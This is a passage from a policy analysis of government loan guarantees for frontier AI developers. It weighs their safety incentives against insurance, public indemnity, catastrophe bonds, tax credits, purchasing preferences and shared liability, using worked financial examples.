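The model contains no subsidy, but its equations imply that giving every developer 10 percent more computing power would give none of them a reason to speed up. Each would put the same amount into research as before and give the extra to customers, because customers bring in no revenue in the model. Real developers probably want more computing power for research than that. If they kept half of the larger total in research, they would finish about half a month earlier, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 76 percent. The effect is small because doubling research computing power speeds up research by only about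 40 percent.

A subsidy that keeps another developer in the race could do more harm. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four, because with four, each developer puts every chip it can into research. Credit support is most valuable to developers that would otherwise struggle to borrow, so it could easily keep one of them in the race.

Developers also respond to safety gains by racing faster. In Gan's model, this cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement from more productive safety research. If safety conditions had the same effect, a programme that needed a 9.1 percent cut in risk would have to aim for a cut of 12 to 14 percent.

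Giving only one developer an incentive to be cautious also works poorly. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the industry gets about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. A programme open to all developers could produce this result if only one found the terms attractive.

### Gambling with guaranteed money

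The earlier option example showed that a guarantee can reward a bold strategy that is no worse on average than a cautious one. Near bankruptcy, owners may even prefer a strategy that is clearly worse.

Suppose a developer owes $10 billion, all of it guaranteed by the government, and its newest model has failed a safety test. If the developer delays the release to fix the fault, its assets will be worth $9 billion when the debt falls due. If it releases the model now, its assets will have a 30 percent chance of being worth $20 billion and a 70 percent chance of being worth $2 billion.

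| | Delay | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the assets | $9.0 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Average amount left for the owners | $0 | $3.0 billion |
| Average cost to the government | $1.0 billion | $5.6 billion |

The owners gain by releasing the model, even though the release makes the company worth less on average and exposes the public to an unsafe product. A safety discount of $80 million a year won't change that decision.

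Owners of any company this close to bankruptcy face the same temptation, with or without a guarantee. But an unprotected lender would try to protect itself by charging more, lending less or demanding early warning of trouble. Under a full guarantee, the government has to manage that risk instead. It could require the developer to keep its assets well above its debts, and stop paying out the loan if the assets fall too low. A developer worth $100 billion with $10 billion of debt has little reason to gamble this way, because its owners would bear most of the loss.

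### Who applies at a uniform fee

A uniform fee can drive away every developer except the riskiest. Suppose four developers want loans of equal size, and the agency knows their average risk but not each one's risk. The earlier break-even formula gives the fee that would cover the agency's expected losses on each developer. Each developer is willing to pay up to a fifth more than its own break-even fee, because private lenders charge for uncertainty as well as expected losses.

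| Developer | Yearly default risk | Fee that covers the losses | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| B | 2% | 1.15% | 1.38% |
| C | 4% | 2.31% | 2.77% |
| D | 6% | 3.46% | 4.15% |

The agency starts with the average fee, 1.88 percent, and A and B decline. It then raises the fee to 2.88 percent, the average for C and D, and C declines too. Only D is left, and the agency must charge it 3.46 percent to break even. If the agency instead keeps the fee at 1.88 percent, C and D stay and the agency loses money on both.

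A safety discount could bring A and B back, but A would need a discount of more than a percentage point. Basing each developer's fee on its own default risk avoids the problem, and market prices can help set the fee where they exist. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached 1,314 basis points a year. At that price, protection on $8 billion would cost about $1.05 billion a year, so a 2 percent public fee of $160 million would be about $890 million below the market price.

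### When lenders expect a rescue

Safety conditions are a much weaker incentive if lenders already expect the government to rescue a large developer. In the earlier example, the guarantee cut the interest rate from 8 to 6 percent. If that expectation had already lowered the private rate to 7 percent, the guarantee would save the developer $100 million a year instead of $200 million. After paying the reduced fee of $80 million, the developer would gain only $20 million, so it would turn down any safety work with a higher net cost.

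CoreWeave's insurance price suggests that lenders don't expect the government to rescue every AI company. They may think a rescue is more likely for a developer that trains the country's strongest models, and officials have given them mixed signals. The Trump administration ruled out a bailout in November 2025, after OpenAI's executives had talked about a federal backstop. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bessent dismissed the possibility that the AI boom posed "systemic" economic risks.

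But in November Bessent called American AI labs "our shield" against foreign AI and said the country had to make sure they kept their lead, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports. A lender could reasonably conclude that the government would not let one of them close.

That month, President Trump also helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned in a scandal. In Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, warn that the episode could lead to a taxpayer bailout. Trump then said he had thought about a federal stake in Nvidia. Bessent objected that the company did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

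Some on both the left and the right oppose a bailout. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. It says Congress must refuse extra funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Horowitz, a conservative, objects that national security can't justify a blank cheque for companies that borrowed too much.

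In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) argues that investors may be taking risks because they expect a rescue like the one in 2008, but he gives no direct evidence of this. He also recounts that members of both parties reluctantly approved the 2008 bailout once the crisis had begun, which shows why a promise to refuse a bailout is hard to believe.

A government can make its refusal to bail out a developer more believable by preparing for the developer to fail. Since the 2008 crisis, US regulators have required large banks to write plans for their own bankruptcy. A similar plan for an AI developer could name who would guard its models, keep serving essential customers and pay the security staff while a court sold the rest of the company. Lenders would then know that the government could let the company fail without leaving its models unprotected.

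Government help can also be less visible. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation and tax relief. They are hostile to the industry and use "bailout" very broadly. Still, relaxing safety rules to save a struggling developer would be particularly harmful, because the company would survive by taking fewer precautions. With a guarantee, Congress can at least see the cost in the budget.

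### A lender that also regulates

A government that has guaranteed a developer's debt has a financial reason to let it release its models on time. If a six-month delay ordered by a safety regulator raised the developer's default risk that year from 3 to 8 percent, the expected loss on the $8 billion guarantee would rise by $240 million. The developer could also warn officials that a delay might cause a default and cost taxpayers the full $4.8 billion.

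No government yet seems to face this choice over a frontier developer's loan, so the closest evidence comes from government shareholdings. The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute analysis in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that a stake in Nvidia could complicate export controls, because the government would be restricting sales by a company it partly owns.

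AI developers may be the next companies in which the government takes a stake. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Trump suggested federal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview, and threatened penalties for rogue AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

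Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official quoted in Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, calls the government's ownership stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry. A guarantee gives the government similar leverage through the fee and the instalments. But a government that wants to use this leverage may still fear the loss that could follow.

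The conflict is milder for a guarantor than for a shareholder, since a guarantor gains nothing extra from a highly successful release. A programme that took shares or warrants along with its guarantees would lose that advantage. Federal deals often combine the two. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts at least 16 deals with companies in metals, minerals and natural resources, and eight of those deals include loans. Declining to take shares can be expensive, though. Mint values the government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel at roughly $41 billion, even after a sharp fall.

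### Safeguards

Restricting the loan to safety projects may not prevent the scale effect, because money is interchangeable within a company. Suppose the government guarantees $1 billion for a highly secure data centre, and the developer had already planned to spend $600 million of its own money on a more modest one. The loan frees that $600 million for training stronger models. An auditor could easily miss this effect, because all the borrowed money would have gone into the data centre as required.

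The restriction still helps. For the developer planning $50 billion of capacity, $600 million adds 1.2 percent to scale. If risk is proportional to scale, the data centre needs to cut the risk per unit by only about 1.2 percent to offset the increase. The restriction would fail completely only if the developer had planned to build the same secure data centre anyway.

The government could instead guarantee only debt that the developer already owes, so that the programme doesn't directly fund new chips. But with lower interest bills, the developer can borrow more elsewhere unless the contract caps its total debt, and even then it may be able to raise money by selling shares.

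Capping the government's exposure limits both the scale effect and the pressure to protect the loan. With a cap of $8 billion, the programme would be small compared with Nvidia's guarantees, which Horowitz puts at up to $118 billion. But the cap also limits the safety discount, and it does little if lenders think the government would exceed it in a crisis.

The most obvious answer to the conflict of interest is to separate the lending agency from the safety regulator. The regulator should have its own budget, and the lending agency should have no say over whether a model is safe to release. But if both answer to the president, he can still overrule them. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a November interview, Bessent said the administration needed answers from Nvidia about a possible "culture of non-compliance", while the interviewer noted that Trump wanted Huang back in charge. Leaders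 the president can't easily dismiss would help, if the courts allowed that protection.

The loan contract can also reduce the risk that a delay poses to the lender. If the regulator orders a six-month pause, the repayment date could move back six months, with interest for that period due at the end. Suppose this kept the yearly default risk at 3 percent instead of letting it rise to 8. Six more months of exposure would add about $72 million in expected losses, and even the reduced fee would bring in $40 million. The government would therefore accept about $32 million in net expected losses to avoid a $240 million increase. A developer that had hidden the fault from its inspectors should not get the extension.

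## Compared with insurance, public indemnity and catastrophe bonds

A loan guarantee pays lenders if a developer defaults, but it doesn't compensate people hurt in an accident. Three other tools cover the harm itself. An insurer pays victims on the developer's behalf, up to a limit. Under a public indemnity, the government promises to pay damages that the developer would otherwise owe. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a disaster named in the contract happens, and that money goes towards the damage.

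In the earlier ten-year example, safety work cut the yearly chance of a bankrupting accident from 3 to 1 percent. The table shows how much that work would save the developer each year if each tool's price equaled its expected loss.

| Tool | Who pays after the accident | Saving if it does $10 billion of harm | Saving if it does $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of $8 billion | Government pays lenders $4.8 billion | $96 million | $96 million |
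| Insurance policy of $2 billion | Insurer pays victims | $40 million | $40 million |
| Catastrophe bond of $100 million | Investors pay victims | $2 million | $2 million |
| Indemnity for all harm | Government pays victims | $200 million | $2 billion |

The guarantee gives a stronger safety incentive than the insurance policy here only because the government has more money at stake than the insurer. If the developer were rich enough to survive the accident, the guarantee would save it no money. When the harm is ten times larger, only the indemnity fee changes.

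### AI insurance in 2026

Ordinary insurance for AI is becoming harder to rely on. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one of them removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which includes every frontier developer's main product.

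Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to approve the new AI exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *The AI Coverage Gap*, by her firm Lathrop GPM, describes a harsher "absolute" exclusion that removes all cover if a loss involves AI. But other policies, such as those for cyberattacks, professional errors and claims against directors, may still cover some AI losses, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). The law firm Fenwick finds that some insurers now explicitly promise AI cover, though more exclude it.

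The new exclusions matter less for catastrophes, because developers already had little cover for those. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He estimates that no company in any industry has more than $20 billion of cover in total, whereas investors have valued Anthropic at 48 times that.

### When insurers make companies safer

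Insurance, like a guarantee, can make a company careless unless the insurer inspects the company and charges more for bad practices. Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh this carelessness.

Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. In one recent study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. But cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information after an attack, which reduces what the insurer owes without reducing the harm.

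| Insurers prevent more harm when | Does frontier AI fit? |
|---|---|
| A few companies hold very large policies | Yes, if cover is compulsory |
| Customers give the company little reason to prevent the harm | Yes, for catastrophes that hurt strangers |
| The insurer specialises, or its policyholders own it | No such insurer for AI catastrophes yet |
| The law makes clear who must pay | Not yet |
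| Past losses help to predict future ones | No |
| The harm is accidental | Partly, since criminals and hostile states may misuse models |

Trout came to think that developers take too little care mainly because they are racing for customers, rivals can copy their safety research, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He had expected the main cause to be that developers could not pay for a disaster. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

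An insurer could correct some of this. It doesn't have to choose between safety research and a faster product launch, and a single insurer covering every developer would keep most of the benefit of any research it paid for. Developers won't buy such cover voluntarily, though, so Trout wants a law requiring it. The law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, with policies of perhaps $2 billion or more. It would also bar these companies from insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

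Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is close to the full guarantee fee in the earlier example. But he expects few insurers to sell policies above $500 million. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If they couldn't agree to form one, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk.

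A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would have a direct interest in preventing claims. But it might be reluctant to penalise a member whose executives sit on its board. And if courts judged negligence against common industry practice, a single insurer could save money by keeping that practice lax. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

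The hardest problem is telling a careful developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that insurers may have to base premiums on crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves. These premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but they wouldn't reward better testing. The insurer could still make particular tests a condition of cover. If developers legally needed insurance to operate, that condition would be harder to avoid than one attached to a loan they could refuse.

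Insurers' record in other catastrophes is encouraging only for dangers they had considered. The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet claims that year equaled only 32.4 percent of American cyber premiums. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers covering lost business income had overlooked the risk and suffered heavy losses. An AI insurer might price the risk of model theft but fail to anticipate the kind of accident that happens first.

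Insurance also has trouble with harm that appears late. Some policies cover any harm caused during the policy year, even if the victims claim decades later, as asbestos victims did. This coverage lasts longer than a loan does, but a developer that has closed by the time victims claim won't pay a higher premium for its old mistake.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers offered no cover for nuclear power plants in the industry's early days. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, and in 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

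The owner of a large American reactor must now buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate victims.

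A severe accident could cost far more. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion at the time. That estimate included dismantling the plant, which the American scheme does not cover.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for insurance against the largest accidents. Supporters reply that owners, not taxpayers, would pay the first $16 billion. They can also point to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, after which private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

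The critics are right that free protection has some value, but estimates of that value vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The result depends heavily on the chance of an accident larger than any the United States has had, and estimates for AI would be based on even less evidence.

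The private part of the scheme rewards careful operators. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find. When the government sold indemnity itself, its fee did not reward care. The fee was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could lower it only by building a smaller plant.

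Reactor owners share the cost of an accident, so each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. A similar arrangement would give AI developers the same reason to watch each other, but the cost would be split among far fewer companies. If five developers shared $16 billion equally, each would owe $3.2 billion for a rival's accident, possibly just as customers and investors were abandoning the whole industry.

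### A compulsory public indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government indemnity with fees that would match risk more closely than the nuclear fees did. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

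A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Each year it would ask experts, including the developers' own, how likely those disasters were for models of different sizes. The fee would equal the expected harm, which is the likelihood multiplied by the harm. If the experts saw a 0.2 percent chance that a training run would lead to a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $200 million.

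The developer owes the fee whether or not it could pay for a disaster, which solves the judgment-proof problem. The survey can also cover harm several years ahead, so the fee is not limited to the length of a loan. The fee also makes training large models more expensive, which counteracts the scale effect.

A developer that had to pay the fee would want experts to give low estimates, and nobody could check an estimate until a disaster happened. Trout proposes paying respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

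Suppose the question is whether a certain model has more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Everyone predicts that 20 percent of respondents will answer yes, but 40 percent do. In Prelec's formula, the score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / average share predicted)

Answering yes scores ln(0.40 / 0.20), or 0.69, and answering no scores ln(0.60 / 0.80), or −0.29. A second score penalises poor predictions. Everyone loses 0.10 here, but anyone who predicted perfectly would have lost nothing. The agency would convert the totals into money.

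The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who has privately concluded that a model is dangerous will expect "yes" to be a more common answer than the group as a whole predicts, so she does best by answering yes. This works only if she believes most of the others are also answering honestly.

Whatever their score, developers have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate reduces their fee. If the fee used a simple average of 100 estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.2 percent would save about $2 million on a $200 million fee. Trout suggests making the survey rewards large enough to outweigh such savings, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee. He would also fine developers that coordinated their answers, reward people who exposed them, and make sure most respondents were independent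 experts.

The survey method pays experts to report their beliefs honestly, but they may all share the same mistaken belief. If they all underestimated a danger tenfold, the scoring would not detect the error, and developers would pay a tenth of the proper fee. Trout says the available studies support the method but that it needs more testing.

His sample question for the experts is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on the answer, careful and careless developers would pay the same for models trained with the same computing power, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. He mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how the experts would learn enough about each company to set them. They would probably need the same kind of audits that safety ratings for a guarantee would require.

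A poorly set fee could even make developers less careful. Once they had paid it, the government would owe the damages, so developers would have less to lose from an accident than they do now.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the money from fees to support safety research. Developers would propose projects with research institutes and contribute to the ones they found useful. The government would add to each project through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many contributors. In the standard formula, a project receives

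(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

The reasoning is that research useful to four developers has benefits that none of them would pay for alone. Developers that want lower fees would also have a reason to choose research that reduces the dangers in the survey. But a company that contributed $1 million and secretly gave three partners $1 million each to contribute would collect the $12 million too. There are also so few developers that they could agree to support each other's projects. The government would need to cap its contributions, because the formula doesn't depend on how much the fees have raised.

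### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers have long used catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. A special-purpose company keeps the investors' money in safe assets, usually for three to five years, and the insurer pays them a high yearly return. If the named disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, and otherwise they get it back at the end.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds themselves. Each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of its safety practices. Nobody has built the index yet. It would serve the same purpose as the safety rating in a guarantee programme and raise the same doubts about whether raters can measure safety reliably.

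The article assumes that investors in catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. They would want another 8 to 12 percent, four to six times the expected loss, because nobody can estimate the risk well. Developers would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

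At their initial size, the bonds would create only a weak safety incentive. A developer paying $10 million a year could save at most that much by improving its practices, while the one-point fee discount on the $8 billion guarantee was worth $80 million a year. All five developers' bonds together would cover at most 5 percent of a $10 billion accident.

Investors may also dislike the bonds because an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to crash, so they could lose money on both at once. A hurricane, by contrast, has little effect on the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The article also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers admit, though investors also avoid products they don't understand.

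### Who writes the trigger

A catastrophe bond must define its trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. AI Frontiers discusses three kinds. A court award would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources on its own, would allow fast payment. An industry-wide total of AI losses would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of their rivals' accidents.

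The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a measurable trigger can fail. They paid nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because the disease had not killed enough people in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only after it had spread around the world.

AI triggers would be harder to write because there is no record of past AI disasters to test them against. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a technical failure moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides who receives it. This would secure the money for victims, though they would still have to wait for it.

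Another version of the idea, AI risk bonds, would let each developer choose its own trigger. The bonds are meant for failures of present-day systems, such as a model that persistently presents false information as fact, and deliberately exclude the risk of human extinction. Auditors would assess the developer's controls, and investors would demand a higher return if they thought the system was dangerous or knew too little about it. A developer could borrow more cheaply by being open about its risks.

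Suppose safe assets pay 4 percent a year and investors see a 2 percent chance that a bond will lose everything they put in. Even if they want no extra return for bearing risk, the bond must pay 6.1 percent (1.04 ÷ 0.98 = 1.061). If the chance falls to 1 percent, the bond needs to pay only 5.1 percent, so the reward for being safer is a saving of about 1 percentage point in interest.

But a developer could earn the same reward without making its models safer, by writing a trigger that is half as likely to apply. Supporters expect investors to punish weak triggers, and investors probably would punish vague ones, which lead to lawsuits. But a narrow trigger suits investors, because they keep their money when it doesn't apply. The victims want a broad trigger but have no part in the negotiation, so a regulator would have to write the trigger or at least set a minimum for how broad it must be.

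Short terms are a problem for both kinds of bond, as they are for loans. Developers would pay more for new bonds as their models became more dangerous, but only if they still had to issue bonds. A law could require continuous cover, as it could for insurance.

### An event after which no one could collect

None of these tools could compensate anyone for human extinction, so it is more useful to compare them by whether they would charge a developer for the risk beforehand.

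Private investors have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction. If everyone died, the holder of a catastrophe bond would be no worse off than someone who had kept money in the bank. Insurers have no reason to charge for it either, since they would never receive the claims.

AI Frontiers argues that bonds covering smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely, and Trout expects the same of insurance. This is plausible for some precautions, such as better protection against model theft, which reduces the danger from both ordinary criminals and people planning a global attack. But a developer could also prevent most insured accidents by keeping its models away from power grids and hospitals, while using them internally to build stronger models that it might fail to control.

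A public fee can include the risk of extinction directly. Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay for extinction, so for this risk his indemnity fee is really a tax. US regulators often value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss would justify a fee of $4.4 billion, and a one-in-100,000 chance would justify $44 billion. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of ten, so by choosing one the government would in effect decide whether to let developers train such models at all.

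## Compared with tax credits, liability, purchasing and binding rules

Instead of lending, a government that wants more safety work could cut the taxes of developers that do it, buy from the safest ones, take shares in them, or make the work compulsory. It could also change who pays after a disaster. One proposal would make developers pay for each other's disasters, and another would protect developers certified by an independent body from some lawsuits.

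| Tool | Reaches developers that don't borrow? | Rewards only additional spending? | What someone must measure | Who pays | Lasts beyond a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with a safety discount | No | Only with a good baseline | Safety work and default risk | Government | Only with a separate agreement |
| Tax credit for safety research | Yes, if they owe tax or can get a refund | Partly, if it covers only increases | Safety spending | Government | Yes |
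| Preferential public purchasing | Yes, if they want the contracts | No | Safety of the product | Government | While it keeps buying |
| Shared liability for disasters | Yes | No reward | Each developer's riskiness | Other developers | Yes |
| Liability protection for certified developers | Yes, if they fear lawsuits | No | Compliance with a standard | Developers, and victims who can't sue | While certified |
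| Approval before release | Yes | No reward | Whether a model is safe enough | Developers and customers | Yes |
| Government shareholding | Yes | No | The company's value | Government, unless the shares are a gift | Until it sells |

### A tax credit for safety research

In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, a tax break for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

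Arbel bases the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these treatments. The companies already had plenty of money, so the credit changed what they spent it on, and Arbel expects the same of rich AI developers.

The Orphan Drug Act offers only limited support for a tax credit on AI safety research. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of new drugs isn't a measure of the tax credit's effect alone. Regulators could also decide in advance which diseases counted as rare, whereas safety research has no such clear boundary. A company could therefore claim the credit for work that mainly makes its models more capable.

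Arbel proposes auditing the claims. According to a summary of an earlier draft, Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would draw on industry benchmarks and its experience of reviewing research claims, and would require detailed safety documentation. A tax examiner can check that a team exists and what it costs, but judging whether its research makes a model safer or just more capable would take the same scarce experts as a safety rating.

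*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit that would expire after ten years. Developers would have to publish their findings, with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The eight eligible fields include research on how people work with AI, much of which chatbot companies would do without the credit.

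ARI's memo says that investments "must exceed previous year's baseline spending", which could mean either that the credit covers only the increase or that exceeding the baseline qualifies all of a developer's safety spending. A developer that raised its safety spending from $300 million to $350 million would get $12.5 million under the first reading and $87.5 million under the second. Under the second reading, raising spending from $300 million by just $1 million would still earn a credit of about $75 million. Congress would have to specify the first reading to avoid paying mostly for existing work.

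Even then, the developer pays 75 cents of every extra dollar. If a $100 million defence against foreign hackers would save the developer $60 million in expected losses, the tax credit would add only $25 million, and the developer still wouldn't build it. The $80 million fee discount from the earlier loan example would cover the $40 million gap. But if the defence saved the developer $80 million, the tax credit would be enough, and would cost less than a third as much as the discount. A percentage credit therefore suits work that developers already find nearly worthwhile, but does little for protection that mainly benefits other people.

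### Developers that owe no tax

A tax credit normally reduces a company's tax bill, so it is worth less to a company that owes no tax. Anchin, an accounting firm, explains that unprofitable startups can use the existing US research credit against payroll tax instead. That option is limited to small companies and $500,000 a year. A large developer making losses would have to save its credit for a profitable year.

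The table values an $80 million tax credit for a developer that discounts future money at 12 percent a year.

| When the developer can use the credit | Value today |
|---|---|
| Immediately, against tax or as a refund | $80 million |
| In three years | $57 million |
| In five years | $45 million |
| In ten years | $26 million |
| Never, because it fails first | $0 |

Israel has adopted a compromise, a refundable research credit that became law in April (EY, *Israel publishes incentives law for R&D activities*, 2026). The Israel Innovation Authority says that companies can convert any credit still unused after three tax years into a cash grant.

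A nonrefundable safety tax credit would work best for Alphabet and Meta, which are profitable and have little use for a loan guarantee, and less well for OpenAI and Anthropic. A refundable credit would reach all four, and the government could lose no more than the credit itself on each developer. Under the example guarantee, it could lose $4.8 billion. If the only aim is to pay for safety research, a refundable tax credit is simpler and safer.

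### Buying from safer developers

Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give developers that show leadership in safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. He compares this to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its buying power to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. But the government wanted the vaccines themselves, whereas an agency buying a coding assistant wants good code at a low price and may see safety as an extra.

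The incentive depends on the profit from government contracts and on how much the preference improves a developer's odds of winning them. A $200 million contract with a 40 percent margin would earn $80 million. A preference that raises the developer's chance of winning it from 50 to 70 percent is therefore worth $16 million, a fifth of the yearly fee discount.

Public buyers can also press developers to loosen safeguards. Arbel cites Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War as proof that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers, but in that dispute the department wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on military use of its models. A purchasing preference for safer developers would need a standard that the purchasing agency couldn't waive.

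A tax break for private customers would be more powerful. Arbel suggests that a business might get 10 percent off its AI bill if it chose a certified system. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for US energy-efficiency incentives. But the tax break would cost $1 billion a year on $10 billion of yearly sales, mostly for purchases that customers would have made anyway. It would also make AI cheaper to use, which would bring back the scale effect.

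Arbel thinks public recognition could achieve a good deal at low cost, and proposes a presidential medal for AI safety. He points to a US workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But workplaces need good safety records to join, so the gap doesn't show how much the recognition helped.

### Paying for a rival's disaster

Friedman would make developers collectively responsible for a disaster that one of them couldn't pay for. If a developer caused $150 billion of harm and could pay only $50 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $100 billion, divided according to how risky each one is. Friedman adapts the idea from the state associations that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails.

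If such an accident has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, reducing that to 0.4 percent would save the developer $50 million in expected payments and its rivals $100 million. If the improvement cost $120 million, the developer wouldn't pay for it alone, but its rivals would gain by contributing. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share research that makes everyone's models safer. Since these agreements could break competition law, he suggests an explicit exemption.

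Measuring risk is the weak point again. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. Like the old nuclear indemnity fees, it would discourage growth without rewarding care.

A developer might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to share the bill. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money. He wonders whether this is too strict, because the failed company might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a reckless buyer might acquire its technology. Rivals could instead pay earlier, as a loan that the responsible company must repay.

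The arrangement has no effect if courts rarely find developers liable. It could also conflict with public credit. A careful developer might owe $40 billion for a rival's accident and default on its own government-backed loan, so one disaster could trigger several guarantees at once.

### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

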